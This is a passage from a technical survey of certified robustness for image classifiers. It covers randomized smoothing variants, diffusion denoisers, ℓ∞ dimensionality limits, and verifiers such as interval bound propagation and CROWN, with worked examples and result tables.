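This happens because $\Phi^{-1}$ rises very steeply near 1. Raising the share of correct votes for an image from 99% to 99.9% adds about 0.76σ to its radius. Raising the share for another image from zero to 75% adds less, even though it turns a wrong answer into a right one. A training method can therefore increase its average radius most by raising the vote share on images it already gets right.

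Sun and colleagues found that the newer methods leave more CIFAR-10 images with almost no correct votes than Gaussian training does. They also measured how strongly easy and hard images affect the network's weights. In Gaussian training, an easy image has 0.45 times the effect of a hard one, and in CAT-RS it has 4.28 times the effect.

They then deliberately tried to raise the average radius. They started from Gaussian training, discarded the hard images partway through, showed the network the easiest ones more often, and searched for noise that could still fool it on those. This gave an average radius of 0.760 at $\sigma = 0.5$, slightly above CAT-RS, but accuracy at radius 0 fell to 59.3%. On ImageNet, the same procedure reproduced 85% to 97% of the best method's gain over Gaussian training.

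Newer methods are still useful for some purposes. CAT-RS, for example, certifies almost three times as many images as Gaussian training at radius 1.5, so it is the better choice for someone who needs that radius. But the average certified radius doesn't show what was lost in exchange, which could matter a lot if, say, a face recognition system always fails on the same people. Sun and colleagues surveyed papers from 2020 to 2024 and found ten that claimed a new best result. Seven of these based the claim on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting certified accuracy at each radius instead, or the full distribution of vote shares when the number of samples may vary.

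### Removing the noise first

All of these methods train a classifier specially for noise, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use a large existing classifier. In 2020, Salman and colleagues proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier. The smoothing theorem still applies because the denoiser and the classifier together form a base classifier. Their denoiser still had to be trained. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues removed that step by using a publicly available diffusion model, a type of image generator, as the denoiser.

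A diffusion model generates a picture by starting from pure noise and removing a little at a time. At its core is a network that predicts the noise in an image. At step $t$ of the process, the network expects an image of the form

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ is a known number between 0 and 1. To use the model for smoothing, the program picks the step at which the ratio of noise to image, $\sqrt{(1-\bar\alpha_t)/\bar\alpha_t}$, is closest to $\sigma$. It multiplies the noisy image by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$, asks the network for its noise prediction $\hat\varepsilon$, and subtracts all of the predicted noise at once:

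$$\hat x = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}.$$

The classifier then labels $\hat x$. Removing the noise in many small steps, as an image generator does, would take much longer and let errors build up.

On ImageNet, the denoiser has 552 million parameters and the classifier has 305 million. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the pair certifies 64.4% of images at radius 0.5, while the best noise-trained network in Sun and colleagues' comparison certified 50.2% at the same $\sigma$. The advantage disappears under heavier noise, and with $\sigma = 1.0$ the pair certifies 24.0% at radius 2.0, compared with 26.9% for SmoothAdv.

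Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, explain why. Putting the first formula into the second gives

$$\hat x = x + \sigma(\varepsilon - \hat\varepsilon),$$

so any error in the predicted noise ends up in the image, multiplied by $\sigma$. On 3,000 CIFAR-10 images, they found that the gap between the original and the denoised image widens steadily as $\sigma$ increases. The classifier then has to label pictures unlike any in its training data. Their remedy is to search for the noise that causes the most trouble after denoising, and to train the classifier on the results.

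Under heavy noise, the denoiser may also return a convincing picture of the wrong thing. Jang, Kim and colleagues call such pictures hallucinated in *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024). Ordinary fine-tuning on denoised images makes the problem worse, because it trains the classifier to label a picture that now shows a dog as "cat", for example. Their method, FT-CADIS, leaves out any denoised copy that the classifier does not assign to the original class, and adds adversarial training only for images whose copies all keep their class. It updates about 1% of the classifier's parameters, and on ImageNet it raised certified accuracy at radius 2.0 from 29.5% to 39.4%.

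### Every noisy copy has to count

FT-CADIS discards bad copies only during training, which is safe. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that doing the same during certification, by counting only the votes in which the classifier is confident, can produce false certificates.

Suppose a filter discards nine of every ten noisy copies, and "cat" wins 90% of the remaining votes. "Cat" then has only 9% of all the copies. The theorem limits how fast a class's share of all the copies can change when the image changes, but its share of the remaining votes can change faster because the number of votes that pass the filter also changes.

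Khilji and colleagues give an example with a single input number, $\sigma = 1$ and a filter that requires more than 90% confidence. At one input, the top class has 57.6% of the votes that pass the filter. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.19, but the answer changes at a distance of 0.10. They also found label changes inside radii computed this way for AuditVotes, a published system with a confidence filter.

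The fix requires no change to the classifier. The program divides each class's votes by the total number of copies, including the discarded ones, and puts the shares of the top class and the runner-up into the two-class formula. In the example this gives exactly 0.10.

### Doing both jobs in one network

Diffusion smoothing runs two large networks on every noisy copy of an image. Lei, Berner and colleagues replace them with one network, rRCM, that labels each noisy copy directly (*Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, 2025).

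Lei and colleagues first train the network without labels. They add the same draw of noise to an image at two slightly different strengths, then train the network to represent the two versions similarly to each other and differently from other images. Repeating this at all noise levels links each very noisy image to its clean original through a chain of small steps. Matching noisy images directly to clean ones gave worse results. They then fine-tune the network on labelled images, separately for each $\sigma$, with a penalty much like consistency regularization.

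With 10,000 samples per image, the 90-million-parameter version took 6 seconds to certify an ImageNet image. Diffusion smoothing with a classifier of the same size took 3 minutes and 52 seconds on the same type of graphics card. The largest version, with 177 million parameters, certified 32.6% of images at radius 2.0, compared with 21.2% for diffusion smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the 90-million-parameter version certified 61.4% at radius 0.5 and 39.2% at radius 1.0, compared with 55.0% and 37.4%.

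The size of such gains depends heavily on the baseline. For off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing on ImageNet at radius 2.0, Lei and colleagues list a certified accuracy of 21.2%, while other papers give 24.0% and 29.5%. Lei and colleagues used a smaller classifier than Carlini and colleagues did, and they certified only 500 images, which alone gives a figure of this size a standard error of about two percentage points. A lead of two or three points between papers therefore means little. The gap between FT-CADIS's 39.4% and rRCM's 32.6% at this radius is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference.

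### One noise level cannot suit every radius

Published results usually show the best certified accuracy at each radius, whichever $\sigma$ produced it. This is a fair way to compare training methods, but no single classifier achieves all of those figures. Here are the results for the largest rRCM network on ImageNet, in percent, with a separate row for each $\sigma$:

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
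|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 77.4 | 64.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 68.2 | 59.2 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 57.2 | 51.0 | 43.4 | 37.2 | 32.6 | 25.0 |

A user has to choose one value of $\sigma$. Going from $\sigma = 0.25$ to $\sigma = 1.0$ raises the largest radius that sampling can certify but lowers accuracy at radius 0 by 20 percentage points.

More noise can shrink the certified radius. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) examines a class that occupies a limited region of image space. As $\sigma$ grows, the certified radius of an image in that region first increases, then falls to zero because most of the noisy copies land outside the region. The best $\sigma$ therefore differs from image to image.

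Choosing $\sigma$ separately for each image is hard because the certificate requires the same $\sigma$ throughout the ball. If the program picks $\sigma$ by looking at the image, an attacker's change to the image might also change $\sigma$. Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues point out in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* that an early method by Alfarra and colleagues was unsound for this kind of reason, except in a version that stores every earlier test image. A method by Súkeník and colleagues was sound but could adjust $\sigma$ only slightly.

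Jeong and Shin's multiscale smoothing tries the largest noise level $\sigma$ first and moves to a smaller one only if the larger one fails to certify the image. This tends to choose too much noise, because the largest $\sigma$ that certifies an image often doesn't give the largest certified radius.

### Letting a second vote choose the noise

Dual Randomized Smoothing, the method from Sun and colleagues that chooses a noise level for each input, rests on a simple theorem. Let $\sigma(x)$ be the noise level for image $x$. Suppose $\sigma(x)$ is the same for every image within a distance $R_\sigma$ of the original, and the ordinary certificate at that noise level has radius $R_c$. Then the prediction stays the same within a distance of

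$$\min(R_\sigma, R_c).$$

Inside $R_\sigma$, the original and the altered image get the same noise, so the ordinary proof applies. The team also wrote the proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The method uses randomized smoothing a second time to guarantee that the noise level stays constant. A smaller network, the noise estimator, assigns each image a noise level of 0.5 or 1.0 on ImageNet, and 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0 on CIFAR-10. The program smooths this network with a fixed $\sigma$ of 1.0, and the vote determines both the noise level and the radius $R_\sigma$ within which that choice cannot change. If the estimator chooses 0.5 with a radius of 0.7, and the classifier has a radius of 1.2 at that noise level, the final certificate has a radius of 0.7, the smaller of the two.

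To train the estimator, the team computed a rough certified radius for each training image at each candidate noise level, using 100 noisy copies. They turned these radii into soft labels, which distribute weight across the noise levels instead of marking only the best one. Choosing the middle level is essential for an image with radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, but makes little difference for one with radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Preparing the labels for ImageNet took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

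To keep the total risk of a false certificate at 0.1%, each of the two votes is allowed at most a 0.05% chance of failing. The chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of these limits, even if the failures tend to occur together. The stricter limit reduces the radius only slightly, from 2.290 to 2.288 for an estimated vote of 99% with 100,000 samples and $\sigma = 1$. The extra computation is a bigger drawback, since a CIFAR-10 certificate takes 22.58 seconds, about 60% longer than with standard smoothing.

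Sun and colleagues tested their method on ImageNet with Carlini and colleagues' denoiser and classifier. In the table, "fine-tuned" means Sun's team trained the classifier further on denoised images at the noise levels the estimator selected. Multiscale uses a fine-tuned denoiser instead. The certified accuracies are in percent.

| Method | σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
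| Diffusion smoothing, off the shelf | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0 |
| Diffusion smoothing, off the shelf | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Dual, off the shelf | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Multiscale, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual, fine-tuned | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

At radii 0.5 to 1.5, fine-tuned Dual smoothing certifies between one and five percentage points fewer images than the fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5, but at radius 2.0 it certifies 17.0% of images, where the fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 certifies none. This makes it a good choice for someone who needs a range of radii from one classifier. Fine-tuning accounts for part of the result. Without it, Dual smoothing trails the fixed $\sigma$ of 0.5 by about ten points at radius 0.5, and at radius 1.5 it does worse than either fixed noise level.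 On CIFAR-10, fine-tuned Dual smoothing also certifies fewer images at radius 0.5, with 45.3% compared with 49.5% for off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing with $\sigma = 0.5$.

The paper's abstract reports ImageNet gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains over Multiscale, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, Multiscale is ahead by 8.2 points. Dual smoothing certifies an image at that radius only if the estimator chooses the higher noise level and both certificates reach 2.0.

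A better base classifier can raise certified accuracy at large radii more than a flexible $\sigma$ can. With $\sigma$ fixed at 1.0, the 177-million-parameter rRCM network certifies 37.2% at radius 1.5 and 32.6% at radius 2.0, more than Dual smoothing does with a much larger pair of networks. At radius 0.5, Dual smoothing does better, with 60.6% against 51.0%. Lei and colleagues used ten times as many samples, but in their tests of the 90-million-parameter version this added at most one percentage point. Lin and colleagues' 2026 ImageNet figures, 58.2% at radius 0.5 and 46.5% at radius 1.0, are estimates rather than certificates, and are lower than those of off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing.

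The two kinds of improvement can be combined, because the Dual smoothing theorem allows a different base classifier at each noise level. Sun and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with one classifier for $\sigma = 0.25$ and another for $\sigma = 1.0$. When they replaced both with stronger ones, the whole system improved, and only the estimator had to be retrained.

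## Why smoothing weakens as images grow

The smoothing certificates described so far cover changes up to a given Euclidean length. Much of the research on attacks uses the ℓ∞ norm instead, often with a limit of 8/255. A smoothing certificate also guarantees an ℓ∞ radius, but this radius shrinks as the image gets larger. Four theorems from 2020 and 2021 prove limits on ℓ∞ certificates from smoothing, under assumptions that a certificate can sometimes avoid. They are often mistaken for proof that smoothing can never give useful ℓ∞ certificates for large images.

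### From one norm to the other

If an attacker changes each of $d$ numbers by $\epsilon$, the change has an ℓ2 length of $\epsilon\sqrt{d}$. No change within an ℓ∞ radius of $\epsilon$ is longer than that, so an ℓ2 radius of $R$ guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

$$\frac{R}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

Gaussian smoothing can't use the vote alone to certify an ℓ∞ ball larger than the one that fits inside its certified ℓ2 ball. The certified region is exactly that ℓ2 ball, and the corners of any larger ℓ∞ ball lie outside it.

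| Data set | $\sqrt{d}$ | ℓ2 length of a change of 8/255 to every number | ℓ∞ radius guaranteed by an ℓ2 radius of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.0 | 0.88 | 18.2/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 55.4 | 1.74 | 9.2/255 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 110.9 | 3.48 | 4.6/255 |
| ImageNet | 388.0 | 12.17 | 1.3/255 |

FT-CADIS certified 39.4% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, a strong result in that norm. In the ℓ∞ norm, that radius guarantees protection only against changes of a single brightness step in an 8-bit image. Guaranteeing this protection requires an ℓ2 radius of at least 1.52.

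Certifying an ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 on ImageNet takes an ℓ2 radius of 12.17. With 100,000 samples the largest possible radius is 3.81σ, so $\sigma$ would have to be at least 3.2, more than three times the range from black to white. The ImageNet results in the previous section use a $\sigma$ of 1.0 at most. On CIFAR-10, a $\sigma$ of 0.46 could be enough, but few images get the nearly unanimous votes this would require. Sun and colleagues report that off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing certifies 7.3% of CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.75.

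### Other shapes of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise might suit other norms, and this turned out to be right for the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) looked for the shape of noise that overlaps most with a slightly shifted copy of itself when the attacker chooses the direction of the shift. They found that it is the Wulff crystal, which physicists had long used to describe how crystals form. It is a sphere for ℓ2 attacks and a cube for ℓ1 attacks.

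Smoothing with Laplace noise certified 48% of ImageNet images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 14% at a radius of 4. Later, smoothing with noise spread evenly over a cube raised these figures to 55% and 25%. Training the network to give stable outputs under noise further raised the figure at radius 4 to 39%.

For ℓ∞ attacks in three dimensions, the best shape for the noise is a rhombic dodecahedron. In high dimensions, the best shape is too complicated to sample from, but a sphere, which is the shape of Gaussian noise, does almost as well. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, spherical noise did better against ℓ∞ attacks than cubic noise.

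Cubic noise is in fact a terrible choice here. Suppose the noise on each number is uniform between $-r$ and $r$, and the attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every number. The original and shifted clouds then overlap in a fraction

$$\left(1 - \frac{\epsilon}{2r}\right)^d$$

of their volume. With $r = 1$ on ImageNet, a shift of one brightness step leaves an overlap of about $10^{-128}$, so the vote at the original image gives no information about the vote at the altered one. To keep the overlap at one half, $\epsilon$ has to shrink in proportion to $1/d$, which is much faster than the $1/\sqrt{d}$ of Gaussian noise.

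### Where the square root comes from

A simple classifier shows why no ordinary independent noise beats Gaussian noise against ℓ∞ attacks. It adds up the pixel values in the noisy image and labels the image "dark" if the total is below a threshold and "bright" otherwise. The noise on each value is independent and symmetric about zero, with standard deviation $\sigma$, but it needn't be Gaussian.

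The noise on different numbers partly cancels, so the noise in the total has a standard deviation of only $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. The attacker adds $\epsilon$ to every number, and nothing cancels, so the total rises by $\epsilon d$. Measured in standard deviations, the attack moves the total by

$$\frac{\epsilon d}{\sigma\sqrt{d}} = \frac{\epsilon\sqrt{d}}{\sigma}.$$

Now set the threshold so that "dark" gets a share $p$ of the vote. The sum of so many independent terms is close to normally distributed, so the threshold lies about $\sigma\sqrt{d}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$ above the clean image's total. The answer changes once $\epsilon d$ exceeds that distance, which happens when

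$$\epsilon > \frac{\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{d}}.$$

A certificate based only on $p$ must hold for every base classifier with that vote, including this one, so its ℓ∞ radius can't be larger. Gaussian smoothing achieves this radius.

The normal approximation fails for noise with rare, enormous spikes. Chebyshev's inequality covers that case, with a looser limit of $\sigma/\sqrt{2(1-p)d}$. For a 99% vote this is 7.07$\sigma/\sqrt{d}$, compared with 2.33$\sigma/\sqrt{d}$ for Gaussian noise, so spikes could increase the radius by a factor of about three at most. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar et al., 2020) proves the general result for a wide class of independent noise. In any ℓq norm with $q$ above 2, the largest radius shrinks at least as fast as $1/d^{1/2-1/q}$. The exponent is zero for the ℓ2 norm and one half for ℓ∞.

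### What the other theorems assume

Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, drop the assumption that the noise is independent from one number to the next. They fix a gap $\gamma$ between the vote shares of the top class and the runner-up, and require the certificate to hold for every base classifier with a larger gap. For the ℓ∞ norm, the average variance of the noise must then be at least

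$$\frac{\epsilon^2 d}{800}\cdot\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^2}.$$

Blum and colleagues conclude that the noise will eventually drown out a high-dimensional image. Their formula shows that the variance must grow with $d$, but its constant, which they did not try to optimize, is too small to prove that this happens for images of today's size. To certify an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255 on ImageNet with a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula requires a noise level of only 0.24, which classifiers handle well. Gaussian noise would need a $\sigma$ of 9.5 to certify the same radius.

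The theorem of Yang and colleagues covers every norm from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ and restricts the noise least, even letting it differ arbitrarily from image to image. If a certificate uses only the probability of the top class, its ℓ∞ radius is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$, and its ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii can't grow with image size. The proof treats smoothing as a map from images to probability distributions and uses a known limit on how well such a map can preserve distances.

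Some condition on accuracy is necessary, because a classifier could otherwise be made perfectly robust by adding enough noise to hide every image. Yang and colleagues require that any two images at least a distance of 1 apart remain distinguishable after smoothing. They consider this very mild, but it is stricter for ℓ∞ than it looks, because two photographs are already that far apart if they differ only in one pixel value, which is 0 in one and 1 in the other. No classifier of photographs needs to tell such a pair apart. Under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 4$, the best possible guess at which of the two was shown is right only 55% of the time, yet a large object might still be recognizable. The theorem therefore doesn't establish how much noise can be added to a photograph before a classifier can no longer recognize what it shows.

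Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Completing the Picture*, extend the results to the ℓ2 norm, for any continuous noise that is symmetric about the origin. Their limit is roughly

$$\frac{5}{\sqrt{d}}\,\rho_p,$$

where $\rho_p$ is the radius of a ball that contains a share $p$ of the noise. Wu and colleagues summarize this as a radius that scales with $1/\sqrt{d}$, which might suggest that ℓ2 certificates also shrink on larger images. They shrink only if the total length of the noise stays fixed. With Gaussian noise of a given $\sigma$, the ball's radius is about $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, so the limit is about 5σ for an image of any size. For spherical noise, a similar bound limits the ℓ∞ radius to about $5\sigma/\sqrt{d}$.

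### A second vote with shorter noise

All four theorems assume that the certificate uses only vote shares at the original image. The earlier example of a classifier with a 51% vote and an infinite true radius shows how far below the true radius such a certificate can fall. Collecting more information takes a lot of computation, though. Yang and colleagues mention a method that computes many statistics of the base classifier and takes 100 times as long. Other methods use the size of the smoothed classifier's gradient, but the improvement is small and requires many samples.

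*Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adds a second vote among noisy copies of the image drawn from a different distribution, typically the same noise without the longest draws. A standard certificate has to allow for the worst possible base classifier, which has a flat boundary close to the image and so also gets some of the shorter draws wrong. If the real network gets all of the shorter draws right, it can't be that classifier, and the certificate no longer has to allow for it.

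They prove that this can remove the dependence on image size. The base classifier must be right on essentially all noisy copies within a certain distance, one that covers a fixed share of ordinary Gaussian noise. Smoothing then uses a variant of Gaussian noise with more weight near the centre. For a large enough $d$, the certified ℓ2 radius is at least

$$0.02\,\sigma\sqrt{d},$$

so the ℓ∞ radius is at least 0.02σ on an image of any size. On ImageNet the ℓ2 radius would be 7.8σ, about twice the maximum for ordinary smoothing with 100,000 samples. With $\sigma = 0.5$, that is an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.5/255.

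The weak point is the assumption that the classifier makes essentially no errors nearby, which a finite sample can't confirm. Li and colleagues report that well-trained ImageNet classifiers may meet it on a significant share of images. Their procedure doesn't rely on the assumption, since it computes a sound radius from the two measured votes. With 100,000 samples, it certified larger radii than the standard formula on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and with 200,000 to 800,000 samples the radius increased in line with the theory. *Effects of Exponential Gaussian Distribution on (Double Sampling) Randomized Smoothing* (2024) proves that the radius grows with $\sqrt{d}$ for another family of noise, under a slightly weaker assumption. In theory, double sampling can therefore keep smoothing from weakening as images grow, but nobody has yet used it to reach 8/255 on ImageNet.

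### Smoothing in fewer dimensions

Photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so perhaps $d$ is the wrong number to count. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, find the main directions in which the training images vary, discard the rest of each image, and add noise only in the directions they keep. If smoothing there certifies a radius $R$, the certificate for the original image covers every change $\delta$ with

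$$\|U^{T}\delta\|_2 \le R,$$

where the columns of $U$ are the directions they keep. The discarded part of $\delta$ can be as large as the attacker likes, because the classifier never sees it. The certified region is a cylinder instead of a ball.

This removes a real weakness, because on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, attacks in the discarded directions fooled ordinary classifiers even though those directions added nothing to accuracy. Pfrommer and colleagues also report certified regions many orders of magnitude larger in volume than those of earlier methods. But volume is a poor guide to robustness in so many dimensions, since increasing a ball's radius by 10% on CIFAR-10 multiplies its volume by about $10^{127}$.

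The cylinder may not contain a larger ℓ∞ ball. Brightening every pixel equally is close to one of the main ways photographs differ, so the projection leaves that change almost intact. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radius is then still about $R/\sqrt{d}$, and it improves only if the classifier can tolerate more noise after the projection.

Khilji and colleagues (2026) study smoothing in which the program discards any noisy copy that falls outside a feasible set. If the set is convex, the ordinary formula is valid for the votes that remain. For some other sets, a certificate based on the spread of the remaining noise is better than one that counts the discarded copies as lost votes. In an example with two separate bands, the classifier's answer changes at a distance of 0.1. The certificate based on spread reaches 0.095, while the one based on lost votes reaches 0.041. These gains are useful for filtered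 classifiers, but the experiments use small images and ℓ2 distances, so the gains don't yet help with ℓ∞ attacks on large images.

### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

A larger picture of the same object has more pixels to average over. Suppose a program shrinks a 224 × 224 image to 32 × 32 by averaging each 7 × 7 block of pixels, then smooths the small image. If no pixel value in the large image changes by more than $\epsilon$, no average does either, so an ℓ∞ certificate for the small image also holds for the large one. The certified ℓ∞ radius is then $R/55.4$ instead of $R/388$.

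Smoothing the small image at a given $\sigma$ is like adding seven times as much noise to the large one, since averaging 49 independent draws divides their standard deviation by seven. This is consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues because shrinking violates its accuracy condition. Some images that are far apart in the ℓ∞ norm become identical when shrunk, such as two that differ only by swapping a black and a white pixel within the same block. Shrinking also removes detail that a classifier may need to distinguish 1,000 classes.

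Blum and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 48 and 64, and raised $\sigma$ in proportion, from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. Certified accuracy at each ℓ∞ radius stayed about the same. They present this as support for their theorem, because the noise had to grow with $\sqrt{d}$. But it's also evidence against their pessimistic conclusion, because the classifier remained about as accurate despite the extra noise. Enlarging is the easiest case, however, since the larger image contains no new detail that noise could destroy.

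Real photographs fall well short of it. With $\sigma = 1.0$, off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing gets 56.0% of ImageNet images right at radius 0, compared with 48.0% on CIFAR-10, even though ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes. It certifies 24% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 2.0, and the same percentage of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of about 1.1 with the better choice of $\sigma = 0.5$. The ImageNet radius is a little less than twice as large, but it would have to be seven times as large to guarantee the same ℓ∞ radius. The guaranteed ℓ∞ radii are about 1.3/255 on ImageNet and 5/255 on CIFAR-10. The comparison is rough because the ImageNet networks are also larger, but higher resolution seems to recover only a small part of what the norm conversion loses.

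### Two brightness steps on CIFAR-10

On images as small as CIFAR-10's, smoothing can still compete in the ℓ∞ norm. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 2/255 fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.44. In 2020, Blum and colleagues combined smoothing with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and certified 62.6% of images at 2/255 with 78.8% clean accuracy. The methods without smoothing in their comparison, including interval training, certified 45.9% to 54.0%.

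Networks trained with interval bounds have since reached about 65%. Off-the-shelf diffusion smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$ certifies 57.0% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, which is larger than the 0.44 needed to cover 2/255. Linear interpolation between its results at radii 0 and 0.5 gives about 61% at 0.44. The rRCM network certified 61.4% at radius 0.5, so it certifies at least that share at 2/255. Interval training is therefore probably ahead by only a few percentage points, and it loses more clean accuracy. The CNN7 that certified 64.4% had a clean accuracy of 78.8%, while the off-the-shelf smoothed classifier classifies 86.6% of images correctly at radius 0.

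## Interval bounds and tighter verifiers

The interval-trained networks in that comparison get their certificates without noise or voting. Interval bound propagation (IBP) calculates lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value that hold for every image in the ball. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything about an ordinary network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) addressed this in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* by training networks to have tight interval bounds. Other verifiers leave the network unchanged and use more computation to get tighter bounds.

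### Passing a box through a network

An ℓ∞ ball is a box, because each input number has its own range whatever the others do. A centre $\mu$ and a radius $r$ for each number describe it completely. An affine layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights $W$ and adds a vector $b$. It turns the box into ranges with

$$\text{centre } W\mu + b, \qquad \text{radius } |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ without its minus signs. The signs don't matter for the radius because the worst case moves each input in whichever direction pushes the output further.

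Between affine layers, most of these networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero. ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so IBP applies it to both ends of the range, and $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(l,0), \max(u,0)]$.

Here is a network small enough to check by hand:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad \text{margin} = h_1 - h_2.$$

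At the input $(1, 0.5)$ the margin is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$. With a radius of 0.3, $x_1$ runs from 0.7 to 1.3 and $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Sum | Centre | Radius | Range | Range after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 to 2.1 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.1 | 0 to 1.1 |

The lowest margin these ranges allow is $0.9 - 1.1 = -0.2$. That is below zero, so IBP proves nothing.

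The network is robust at this radius because the true minimum of the margin is 0.4. If $x_1$ is at least $x_2$, both neurons are active, $x_1$ cancels out and the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.4. If $x_1$ is smaller than $x_2$, the second neuron outputs zero and the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 1.4.

Every range in the table is exact, so the error comes from the final subtraction. Neuron $h_1$ is 0.9 only when $x_1$ is 0.7, and $h_2$ is 1.1 only when $x_1$ is 1.3. IBP tracks a range for each neuron but not how the neurons depend on shared inputs, so it combines two extremes that no single input can produce. This happens even when the ReLUs have no effect. At a radius of 0.2, both neurons are always active and the margin is $2x_2$, which has a minimum of 0.6, but IBP gives a lower bound of only 0.2. In a deep network, these errors occur at every layer and build up.

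### Keeping the inputs in the formula

Linear relaxation bounds each neuron by linear functions of the inputs instead of by two numbers, so terms that depend on the same input can still cancel. The best-known version is CROWN, which Huan Zhang, Tsui-Wei Weng and three co-authors published in 2018.

Affine layers are linear already. A ReLU needs an approximation only if its input range $[l, u]$ includes both negative and positive values, which makes the neuron uncertain. Otherwise it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. For an uncertain neuron, the ReLU curve lies below the straight line joining its two ends,

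$$\mathrm{ReLU}(z) \le \frac{u}{u-l}(z - l),$$

and above the line $\alpha z$ for any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1.

In the small network the first neuron is always active, so $h_1$ is exactly $x_1 + x_2$. The second is uncertain, with $l = -0.1$ and $u = 1.1$. The margin subtracts $h_2$, so the upper line is the one to use:

$$h_1 - h_2 \ge (x_1 + x_2) - \tfrac{1.1}{1.2}(x_1 - x_2 + 0.1) \approx 0.083x_1 + 1.917x_2 - 0.092.$$

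A linear formula reaches its minimum over a box at the corner where inputs with a positive coefficient take their lowest value and those with a negative coefficient take their highest. Here that corner is $(0.7, 0.2)$ and the bound is 0.35, which is enough for a certificate. The bound is 0.05 too low at that corner because the line gives 0.55 there, while the ReLU neuron outputs 0.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN starts from the margin and works backwards. At each layer it replaces every neuron with its upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the neuron's coefficient, until only the inputs are left. The lines depend on $l$ and $u$, so CROWN first runs the same backward calculation for the neurons in earlier layers.

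The choice of $\alpha$ matters when a neuron's output is added instead of subtracted. If the margin were $h_1 + h_2 - 1$, $\alpha = 0$ would give a bound of −0.1 and $\alpha = 1$ would give 0.4. CROWN picks $\alpha$ by a simple rule, while its successor α-CROWN searches for good values by gradient ascent. Every $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search can only weaken the certificate.

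### Splitting on a neuron

The last 0.05 is lost because the second neuron may be active or inactive, and one straight line has to cover both. A verifier can instead treat the two cases separately:

- If $x_1 - x_2 \ge 0$, the margin is $2x_2$, which is at least 0.4.
- If $x_1 - x_2 \le 0$, the margin is $x_1 + x_2$, which is at least 0.9 anywhere in the box.

The smaller of the two bounds is 0.4, the true minimum.

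Branch and bound does this repeatedly:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin. If it is above zero, this case is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for an adversarial example. If one turns up, the network is not robust and the search ends.
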